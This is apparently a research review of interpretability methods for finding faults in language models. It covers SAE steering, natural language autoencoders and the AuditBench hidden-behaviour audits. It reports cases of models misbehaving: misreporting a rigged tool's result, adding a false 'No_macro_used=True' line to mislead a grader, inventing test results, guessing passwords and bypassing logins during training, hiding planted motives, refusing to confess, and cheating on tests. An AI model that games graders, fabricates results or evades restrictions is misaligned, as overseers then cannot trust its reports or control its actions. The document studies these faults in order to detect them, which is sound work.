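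The judge adds some uncertainty to all these scores. Jørgensen and Hansen steered a model with a feature labelled as ornithology and asked it for the history of Walt Disney. The model wrote that Disney started life as "a rather plain, mousey-looking bird", but the judge scored it zero on whether it included the concept. They call steering controlled damage, and their examples also show why. One steered model, asked to work out a tip, began multiplying silver medals by bronze ones.

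*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour is suboptimal across several tasks and steering methods. SAEs often split one concept among several features, and some lower-ranked features that point in a similar direction to a probe for the behaviour steer about as well as the top-ranked ones, so adding them should help. Omitting them resembles the missing paraphrases in the fourth test, where an edit leaves part of the concept in place.

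Prompting had the highest average in AxBench, although a fine-tuning method called LoReFT narrowly beat it at one layer of the 2-billion-parameter model (0.701 against 0.698). Prompting's average rose from about 0.71 on that model to 1.07 on the larger one, so its advantage may grow with model size. But AxBench measures how well a method adds a concept to an answer, and debugging usually means removing something. An instruction to ignore a patient's recent flight might work less well than an instruction to mention flights. OpenAI's comparison is still the clearest in favour of fine-tuning for removing a fault. In it, fine-tuning on 120 examples of secure code undid a model's misalignment without using features.

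### When an edit guided by descriptions is worth trying

Labelled text examples cost very little to generate. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write them for less than $0.00006 each, so 144 of them cost under a cent. The usual argument for SAE features, that they need no labelled examples, therefore carries little weight for text. It is harder to know which examples to ask for. A developer who has seen one bad answer about antibiotics might not suspect the flight, but a description such as "air travel" would suggest it. A model could then write a few hundred cases with and without flights, and the developer could use them to fine-tune the medical model or to learn a direction. Because the description is used to choose the examples before the repair, it hardly matters if steering with the feature has a weak effect.

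Editing components makes more sense when nobody can easily produce such examples. An image classifier might rely on marks that one hospital's scanner leaves on its pictures, and realistic scans without the marks would be much harder to generate than a paragraph about a flight. The classifier also doesn't take a prompt, so nobody can tell it to ignore the marks. A person who recognises the marks in a component's exemplars can ablate that component straight away and test the result on the few clean scans available.

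Ablation is also a quick way to test an explanation before attempting a larger repair, because it changes no weights and the developer can undo it immediately. If ablating the "air travel" features on fresh cases makes no difference, and no later component compensates for the ablation, collecting hundreds of examples about flights would probably waste effort.

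## Tracing failures in commercial models to their causes

A developer who controls a model's training can find and correct the training examples that caused a fault, instead of editing the model's components. In 2026, Anthropic researchers studying a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 read descriptions of the model's activations and guessed from them what the faulty examples would look like. They then found such examples in the training data.

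The descriptions came from a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations without dividing them into neurons or features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced NLAs in May.

### Turning an activation into text and back

An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector in place of one of the words in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original vector. Training reduces the average error

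L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation, scaled to length 1, and ĥ is the rebuilt one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report results as the share of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / L₀

where L₀ is the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.8 and the NLA's error is 0.2, the share is 0.75. Their NLAs reached 0.6–0.8.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer outputs words, so it learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for text that leads to a small reconstruction error. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the more successful ones more likely.

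The formula doesn't require the text to make sense, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. They then trained both copies on these descriptions, which brought the share of variance explained to about 0.3–0.4. During reinforcement learning, they penalized the verbalizer for drifting far from this starting point. In some early runs without this initial training, the text became garbled even as the reconstruction improved.

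To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The share of variance explained fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the text's meaning. The writing did get worse as training went on.

### Describing one moment instead of one component

A description such as "Bible verses" is a claim about what a neuron does on every input, whereas an NLA's text describes the model's whole state at one layer and one token of one prompt. That state can combine ideas that no single SAE feature represents, such as a user who writes in English but is "really" Russian. The verbalizer also describes the state without being asked a question, so the developer doesn't need to start with a suspicion.

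But the text doesn't identify anything to ablate. Because it describes only one activation, it also can't be tested the way a component's description can, by counting how often the component activates on inputs that fit the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which part of an activation led to a particular statement. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it might also infer things that the activation doesn't contain. An SAE is less able to do this because it computes its features with simple linear operations.

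NLAs also require a lot of compute. Describing each activation takes about 500 tokens, so it is impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. The reinforcement learning for the open model Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

The choice of layer also matters. In a model that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive, descriptions from an NLA just before the midpoint mentioned the motive, but those from an NLA two-thirds of the way through mentioned only some of the odd behaviours the motive caused.

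### English prompts answered in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or other languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the safety report published with the model in February, gives an example. The model replied in Russian to a user who wrote that they couldn't sleep and were drinking vodka at three in the morning while their mother slept in the next room.

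The descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka", an obvious cue, appeared. At "next", they described a message that "opens with Russian", and at "sitting", "broken English, likely translated from Russian". An SAE feature that promotes words such as "Russia" and "Moscow" also activated at "next". When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

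The researchers then took five transcripts, in each of which the model switched to a different language, and searched the descriptions at every token for the names of languages. In all five, the language of the eventual reply appeared persistently, long before the model wrote anything in it. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the verbalizer wasn't naming languages at random.

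This suggested that the model had learned to look for signs of a user's "real" native language. The researchers guessed that some fine-tuning examples had started out as conversations in other languages, and that someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. They then found training data that matched this description.

That would make the fault a spurious correlation. In the malformed pairs, traces of translation in the English predicted the language of the expected response, although they are no reason to answer an English speaker in Russian. The remedy is to translate the responses or remove the pairs, then train on the corrected data. Ablating the Russia feature would be worse because it could harm the model's answers to people who write in Russian or ask about Russia, and it would not fix the fault in other languages.

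The evidence for this explanation is good but incomplete. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report training the model without the malformed pairs to see if the switching stopped. It is also unclear how much they needed the NLA. Anyone who noticed the switching could have thought to look for English prompts with non-English responses, and language-identification software could find those quickly. The SAE feature pointed to Russia at the same word as the NLA did. The NLA added the idea of a translated message, which explains why the model switched languages on some English prompts and not others.

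The researchers used an NLA on a second fault that may have come from the training data. Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that the answer to a maths problem was 24 but kept writing 48, apparently with growing frustration. They already suspected that the model had memorised problems with wrong answers attached, and used the NLA to investigate that explanation.

In one case from the system card, descriptions named a specific source. Anthropic had published research in which a fictional company, Jones Foods, wanted an AI model to dismiss animal welfare concerns. When a prompt copied the format of that research, an early version of Opus 4.6 occasionally referred to instructions from Jones Foods that weren't in the prompt. The finished model no longer did so in Anthropic's test, but descriptions of its activations still mentioned Jones Foods and December 2024, the month the research came out. The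 verbalizer started as a copy of an early version of the same model, so it may have supplied some of these details from its own memory.

### A tool that returned the wrong number

In another test, a user gave Opus 4.6 a simple arithmetic problem and asked it to use a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 as the tool's result and didn't mention the discrepancy.

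The misreport could have been a deliberate lie or a slip. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then went back to that answer. The descriptions mentioned deception at the misreported number but not at the tokens before it. The researchers therefore concluded that the model registered the discrepancy as it wrote the number and hadn't planned to deceive the user.

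They checked this with an attribution graph, which shows attributions from SAE features to each other and to the output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the question, and one for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's result. Both influenced the answer, but the first had more effect.

The paper presents the graph as confirming what the descriptions had suggested, but Anthropic's system card, published three months earlier, gives a different order of events. The investigation began with SAE features for bugs and deception, which made the researchers suspect a lie. The attribution graph then gave them an innocent explanation. The card uses the NLA, which it calls an activation oracle, only to support the further point that the model recognised its report as misleading after writing it. The two methods agree, but this order makes the case weaker evidence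 that an NLA can produce a correct explanation that researchers confirm afterwards.

The case also shows why it matters where in a transcript features become active. The deception features became active only after the model had given the number, but a reader who saw just a list of active features might miss this and settle on deception as the diagnosis. The timing suggests a different diagnosis and therefore a different repair, though neither account reports one. If the problem is that the model favors its own arithmetic over the tool's output, training it not to lie might not help.

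### Unspoken reasoning about a grader

An automatic grader often scores a model's work during training, and some models learn to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task. In one training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, was told to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. Its written output didn't mention a grader, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions contained explicit reasoning about one and presented the line as a way to mislead it.

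A reader could suspect as much from the script, since a false declaration has no obvious use except to convince whoever checks the work. The descriptions make this suspicion more likely to be right, but the verbalizer might have made the same inference a human reader would.

To test whether such descriptions reflect something that affects behaviour, the researchers used a simpler case. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd one.

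The researchers took the description at the token where the formula's tag closed and changed statements that even numbers were rewarded into statements that they were penalised. They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and steered the model with the difference at that token. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did when steered with a random vector, and every answer was still a number. The edit had changed only what the text said about rewards, so it hadn't simply promoted a particular answer. But the original behaviour depended on the size of the reward and on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it on the version of the model available to customers.

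An earlier test used a rhyme. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Opus 4.6 usually ended the second line with "rabbit", and the description at the line break already mentioned rabbits. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse, "habit" with "house" and carrots with cheese. With Δ for the difference between the two reconstructed vectors, they changed the activation h at the line break to

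h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. When α was high enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that the plan might matter more at another layer, be spread over several tokens, or be reconstructed imperfectly.

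Anthropic has used NLAs most widely to check whether a model suspects, without saying so, that it is being tested. Such suspicion can make a safety test misleading. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports signs of it in 16% of runs of a test of destructive coding, although the model never expressed it in writing. The figure was 26% on a standard coding benchmark and below 1% in real conversations.

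Nobody can check these percentages directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether they changed as expected. Steering the model towards or away from the idea of being tested raised or lowered them, and rewriting test prompts to look more realistic tended to lower them. The percentages are still useful only for comparison. In a test where the model had a chance to blackmail an engineer, suspicion of being tested appeared less often in the descriptions than in the model's own writing, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response. But even the descriptions of tokens next to a written suspicion didn't mention it, so a thought's absence from an NLA's descriptions is weak evidence that the model didn't have it.

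### How often the descriptions are wrong

NLAs often invent details. In the rhyme test, the NLA's description mentioned someone "wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text, and a smaller Claude model checked each claim in the descriptions against that text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or details. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the NLA correctly identified the subject but named a source that the passage didn't mention.

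The researchers also found that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of nearby tokens, and that deleting a true claim tended to harm the reconstruction more. The second pattern was too noisy to settle individual cases. They recommend reading for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur, and confirming anything important by another method.

By these standards, the Russian case is one of the strongest. The claim was about a theme, it recurred across many tokens, and an SAE feature and a changed prompt both supported it. But the accuracy measurements cover only claims about the text the model had read, which anyone can check against that text. Nobody has comparable measurements for claims about what the model intends, which could be either more or less reliable.

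Independent researchers found far more errors in NLAs for smaller open models. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in their descriptions either contradicted the source text or had no support in it. When a source gave a performer's real name, one such NLA produced three different names, all wrong. Some unsupported claims could still be true of the activation, for instance if they describe the model's predictions about upcoming text.

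Despite the errors, the descriptions contained a lot of information. Another language model, given only a description and ten possible continuations of the source text, picked the right one at least 96% of the time. A developer could therefore learn from a description that a prompt is about somebody's real name, but shouldn't search the training data for the name in the description, because it may be wrong.

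### Why a good reconstruction doesn't make the text true

*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 project from the MATS research programme, tested how much the trained autoencoder depends on the summaries used to start training. In one version, every summary ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Reinforcement learning removed this sentence from the descriptions within 100 steps, because a sentence that is the same in every description doesn't help reconstruct anything.

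In another version, Claude wrote summaries that were deliberately false. The NLA trained on these reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, while nearly everything it wrote was wrong:

| NLA | Variance explained | Claims true of the source text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, normal summaries | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, false summaries | 0.68 | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.61 | 64% for themes, 28% for names, 24% for details |

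The Opus 4.6 percentages come from a different judge and different texts, but the gap is large. The NLA with the worst reconstruction wrote the most accurate descriptions, so a developer can't use the share of variance explained to decide which of two NLAs to trust.

One reason may be that a small part of the text accounts for most of the explained variance. The false summaries still usually quoted the last word of the source correctly. When the MATS project trained an NLA on only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, the NLA explained 0.67 of the variance.

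*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found something similar by changing one specific claim at a time in another Qwen NLA's descriptions. The reconstruction became detectably worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims, though the true share is probably higher because the test isn't very sensitive. Paraphrasing the text did little harm, but hiding its content words ruined the reconstruction, so the general subject seems to matter far more than the specifics.

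In small artificial models whose contents were known exactly, Dingeto also found false statements that the reconstruction depended on. The verbalizer and reconstructor had learned the same wrong wording for something in the activation. A separately trained reconstructor couldn't use this wording, which showed that it was a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paraphrase test might miss such a code, since a careful paraphrase or translation of a false statement preserves its meaning.

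Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training rewards the wrong thing, because a text can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an example from Chalnev, who independently developed a closely related method. Chalnev's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mainly as a sign that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good.

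Researchers disagree about whether more training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat for their Claude NLAs. In the MATS project, the share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as the reconstruction improved. Model size or training length could explain the difference.

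Lek and colleagues also identified useful information that the usual training doesn't reward. If an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, a description that narrows this to "east or west" is informative. But the average of east and west is zero, so the reconstructor can't make a better single guess than before. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation. If that copy could have come from either north or east, the description now helps by ruling out north. On three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information and limited the growth in unsupported claims. It still doesn't check the text against the source, so false claims can earn a reward.

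### Cases from later in 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic had partly automated the reading of descriptions. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a Claude-based agent with an NLA examined transcripts that other monitoring had flagged as concerning. It looked for places where the descriptions differed from or went beyond what the model had written. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

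In one transcript, an early version of the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and offered two strategies. It told the user that the second "wins decisively" in its test runs. The transcript alone proves that this result was made up, because the session had no tool for running code. According to the descriptions at the words "wins decisively", the model "never actually ran it" and was inventing the experiment. These descriptions are evidence about whether the model had lost track of what it had done or was knowingly making up a result. The two causes might call for different training.

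NLAs may also help when a fault first appears after fine-tuning. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and had an NLA describe the difference. For most of the models, the description revealed the word. They also found that an NLA trained for the original model could be reused on lightly fine-tuned versions of it. A secret word is easier to find than a fault nobody has defined, but a developer could use the same comparison to see what a batch of training data had changed.

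The most extensive repair to training in the September card began with a manual review, without any descriptions. While Mythos 5.1 was still in training, Anthropic's staff reviewed its work in environments where models practise using a computer. Some tasks opened on a login screen but didn't supply a password, so the model earned rewards for guessing common ones such as "admin123" or for finding a way around the login. The habit spread to new environments without this flaw, where Mythos 5.1 and every other Claude model tested tried to guess login details in every run. Mythos 5.1 also attempted more serious ways around restrictions in about 20% of runs.

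Anthropic then audited all its computer-use environments. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the card, quotes the card's report that around half rewarded hacking or left an opening for it, and that Anthropic temporarily removed those environments from future training. The password guessing was visible in the model's behavior, so people could find its cause by looking at the tasks that rewarded it.

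## Comparing descriptions with simpler ways of finding failures

Anthropic's staff traced Mythos 5.1's password guessing to its cause without reading any descriptions. Descriptions take time and money to produce, so they are worth having only if they reveal faults that an investigator would miss by questioning the model or searching its training data. Ordinary models are a poor test of this because, without a complete list of their faults, nobody can count the ones an investigator missed. Researchers therefore plant a fault in a model and ask people or agents who don't know what it is to find it.

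The simplest planted fault is a secret word. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) uses twenty copies of a model, each fine-tuned to hint at one word without ever writing it. An investigator either names the word or doesn't, so nobody has to judge how good a finding is.

### A contest to find a hidden motive

In the 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues turned the idea into a contest between human teams. They trained a model with a hidden objective, which was to produce whatever its reward model, the program that scores its answers during training, would score highly. They first trained it on invented documents about a University of Oxford study listing 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as favoring chocolate in recipes and penalizing advice to see a doctor. They then trained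 it to act on 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. To win, a team had to identify the objective behind these behaviors, not just notice individual ones such as adding chocolate to recipes.

Three of the four teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). But four teams are too few to compare tools, and people can't repeat the challenge once they know the answer. AI agents can start afresh as often as researchers like. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described giving the same challenge to agents that could chat with the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had used this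 challenge while developing the agents, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar fault.

According to Anthropic, interpretability tools and semantic search, which retrieves training documents by meaning, were both key to winning. The two may have served much the same purpose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the 2025 agents could win with an SAE trained on the target model's training data, but failed with one trained on text that left out the Oxford documents. They worry that the first SAE was in effect a complicated way to search for the incriminating documents. Marks also acknowledged in an online discussion that plain semantic search was a good baseline in the original contest.

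### Auditing without the training data

In 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes a model's activations in free text. They trained the NLA and an SAE only on general data, without the Oxford documents. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no information about the 2025 contest. Every agent could prompt the target model, and the researchers varied which other tools each agent had and how much of the training data it could search.

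An agent won if its report established that the model knew its habits exploited documented biases of reward models. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, using a rubric that two of the researchers had adjusted until its grades matched their own on 22 reports. The success rates without training data come from Anthropic's summary for general readers:

| Training data the agent could search | Result |
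|---|---|
| None | 12–15% success with an NLA, and under 3% without one, even with other interpretability tools |
| Pretraining text only, which included the Oxford documents | Search alone did well, and the NLA added nothing |
| Pretraining text and all later training data | The NLA raised the success rate, and the SAE did not |

In a typical successful run without training data, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then read the NLA's text for each part of the answer. Some of that text described the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, so it could only confirm a habit the agent had already seen. The NLA mainly helped agents connect the habits to the motive and, like the SAE, didn't help them find many more habits.

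Agents did better with only the pretraining text than with all the training data. They tended to assume that the fault came from later training, so they mostly searched the later data when they had it. With only the pretraining text, they often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Telling agents to search the pretraining text as well might therefore have helped as much as giving them an NLA.

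The NLA's clearest advantage was in the hardest condition, and even there agents failed at least 85% of the time. At a success rate of 13%, ten independent runs would have about a 75% chance of including at least one success, but someone would have to recognise the right report among the wrong ones.

As in the Jones Foods case, the verbalizer may have drawn on its own memory, because it started as a copy of the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that training the NLA drew out the copy's latent knowledge of the Oxford documents. If so, the result is weaker evidence that the motive was readable in the activations, though an auditor who only wants the answer may not mind. One could test this by starting the verbalizer from a copy of the model made before anyone planted the motive.

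### AuditBench

Studying one motive in one model can't show which tools work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built AuditBench, a set of 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every conversation. Others appear only in certain situations. One model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, one subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and one cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

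Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They fine-tuned some models on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess. Half of the models saw only examples of good evasions, and the other half were trained with KTO, a stricter method that also penalises confessions. They report that before this second round of training, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and those trained on conversations on about 9%. After KTO, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

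The auditing agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It was told that the target had a planted behaviour, investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, and then submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if a language model judged that any of the ten described the behaviour. Each tool's score is based on 896 runs, 16 on each of 56 models.

Every agent could chat with the target model, and most had one extra tool. Black-box tools use only a model's inputs and outputs. Text completion makes the model continue raw text outside the chat format, user sampling makes it write the user's message, and prefilling forces it to begin its answer with chosen words. Each also had an assisted version, in which a second model wrote up to 100 varied prompts and the agent received all the results. White-box tools also read or change the model's internals.

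| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, assisted | **58.0%** |
| User sampling, assisted | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, assisted | 51.6% |
| The same three without assistance | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated red-teaming program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The SAE tool gave the agent descriptions of the features most active on 50 general prompts. A language model had first removed descriptions about syntax and descriptions from tokens whose features had no common theme. The tool helped little on any type of model. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, did better, beating chat alone on eight of the 14 behaviours. So did steering with a direction derived from prompts that had drawn out confessions.

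The white-box tools helped more or less depending on how the target was trained. The next table averages results across all five tools: the SAE, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which shows what words a middle layer would predict.

| Behaviour planted with | Training against confession | Average change from chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Examples only | +6.7 points |
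| Conversations | Examples only | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

These changes roughly cancel out. Steering towards honesty caused much of the harm, scoring 13 points below chat. The other four tools must therefore have averaged about 3 points above chat, which is still far behind the assisted black-box tools.

The SAE did help in one case. One model argued against regulating AI whenever specific legislation came up. In the version trained on documents and on examples of evasion, agents with chat alone identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs. Agents with the SAE saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led them to ask about policy, and they identified the behaviour in eight runs. But agents with activation oracles did so in 14 runs, and those with assisted prefilling or assisted text completion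 in 15.

This was a limited test of SAE features. The agent couldn't run the SAE on its own prompts, so it couldn't check which features were active when the model behaved oddly. A model that changes its behaviour only for Anthropic's staff may show little sign of it on general prompts. The tool also ranked features by activation alone, whereas OpenAI's researchers had found the features behind misalignment by comparing a model with its earlier version, and had later got better results with attribution. AuditBench is therefore good evidence against giving an agent a list of active features, but weaker evidence against using model comparison or attribution.

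### Why the right evidence may not help an agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigating agent, by having a language model judge whether a tool's output pointed to the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test didn't help the agent. The researchers give three reasons for this.

Agents often used tools poorly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, they never used it. On behaviours that the assisted version reliably brought out in document-trained models, agents with the ordinary version succeeded in only about 15% of runs. When agents could prefill the model's response, they often started it with words the model would probably have written anyway.

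A tool can also distract the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those with only chat, and half of these agents used their questions to test ideas taken from Petri, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to misbehaviour they didn't have, and agents spent time following up these false admissions. On the document-trained models that had learned only from examples of evasion, Petri lowered agents' success by 5 points and honesty steering lowered it by 11.

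Finally, agents could have relevant evidence and still fail to see what it meant. For the model that cheats on programming problems, the SAE showed a feature described as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". The agents responded with general questions about puzzles and coding, and never checked whether the model was writing code just to pass the tests. This also happened with black-box tools. Petri's summaries plainly described another model growing more enthusiastic over a conversation, but agents took this for flattery.

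In the programming case, the description was accurate as far as anyone can tell, but it didn't diagnose the fault. It named a subject, and the fault was something the model did within that subject. A stronger agent might have connected the two, but it would probably also ask better questions in chat, so it is hard to predict whether better agents would narrow the gap between white-box and black-box tools.

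### Better tools on the same models

Two later projects suggest that a tool's results depend heavily on how well it is made. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) rebuilt the honesty steering with a new method and new examples. On AuditBench's document-trained models, agents found the behaviour about 35–39% of the time with the original steering tool, 42–44% without steering, and 83–91% with the rebuilt tool. The rebuilt tool did about as well as assisted text completion, which scored 82.6% and 86.6% on the two groups of document-trained models. A white-box tool that had seemed to make agents less successful became one of the best, so the poor result for SAE features may not be final either. The reported test didn't include the models trained on conversations, on which most tools do worse.

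In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of models to have known behaviours, then trained one small addition to the weights that makes such a model describe its own behaviour. When they attached it to an AuditBench model, agents succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool in their comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues now report 58.0% for assisted text completion, so the lead over black-box tools is very small.

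Both tools make the model itself reveal more rather than describing its components, and the NLA may have worked partly in the same way. On a reconstruction of the model that tries to please its reward model, the introspection adapter brought out 16 of the 52 biases, compared with two for the model on its own, but it never brought out the motive. The NLA helped agents with the motive but not with the list of biases.

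### Comparisons on practical tasks

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing SAEs on detecting when a user wants help with something harmful, a task people already cared about. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B's activations, then tested them on different datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks. They expected a probe limited to a few SAE features to do well on these new datasets because it would be less able to learn accidental patterns in the training prompts.

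An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect, with an AUROC of about 0.999 on the new data. The best single SAE feature did worse, even after the researchers trained the SAEs further on chat conversations. Probes using five or more features came close to the ordinary probe on familiar data but transferred less well to the new jailbreaks, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. This was partly because the SAE lost relevant information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did somewhat worse than the ordinary probe.

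After this and similar results elsewhere, including AxBench's on steering, the team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority, but it remained particularly interested in using them to explore mysterious failures.

Marks objected that the probing experiment is weak evidence about whether SAEs represent concepts well, because even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better. Marks thought a fair test would have people decide which features a probe may use, based on their understanding of those features. The objection matters for debugging because DeepMind chose the features for its probes by statistics, without anyone reading what the features meant.

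When the team read the SAE's features, they found a fault in their own data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless set included questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. The team corrected this and other formatting differences before comparing the probes. The ordinary probe therefore benefited from a correction that the SAE had made possible, so the comparison slightly understates the SAE's value.

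An SAE may not be necessary for this kind of discovery. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that SAEs looked promising for spotting spurious correlations and poor data, but that simple methods achieved similar results. For example, one can train an ordinary probe and read the texts that activate it most strongly, although this requires labelled data. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that SAEs repeatedly seemed to help during the project, but that the improvement disappeared once the researchers had tried hard to find a strong alternative. Reading a probe's top texts is close to reading a feature's exemplars, so these results cast more doubt on whether SAEs are worth training than on whether it is useful to describe what a direction responds to.

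*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods of finding differences in behaviour between two models. Both methods start with the two models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts from real users. In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, then software groups similar differences and summarises each group. The SAE method runs the answers through a separate model with an SAE, picks the features whose frequency differs most between the two sets of answers, and turns those features' descriptions into hypotheses.

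The researchers tested each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. They measured its frequency, the share of prompts on which a judge saw the claimed difference, and its accuracy, the share of those prompts on which the judge identified the right model. The two methods scored about the same on both measures. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, both detected that it gave harmful advice, but only the simpler method detected that its average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. The SAE method tended to describe more superficial features. When a new version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite began using more tables, the simpler method reported the increase in tables, while the SAE method reported more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters used to draw them.

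### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Defenders of interpretability can argue that planted faults are a poor guide to real ones, and researchers who plant them largely agree. Anthropic says artificial behaviours may be unrepresentative. Sheshadri and colleagues note that fine-tuning on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, so a natural fault that develops more diffusely could be harder to find. If so, white-box tools might do even worse on real faults than on planted ones.

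The objection also weakens the case for the black-box tools. Assisted text completion did best on models that learned their behaviour from documents, perhaps because continuing a document resembles their training. On models trained on conversations and then with KTO, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. If natural faults are more like the ones in these models, AuditBench's results give little reason to prefer either kind of tool.

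Some planted faults barely affect a model's behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, which are based on Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and did so clearly more often than the original Qwen. If a tool fails to find the behaviour in one of the other six, the tool may not be to blame. The main AuditBench results use the larger Llama models, all of which showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama.

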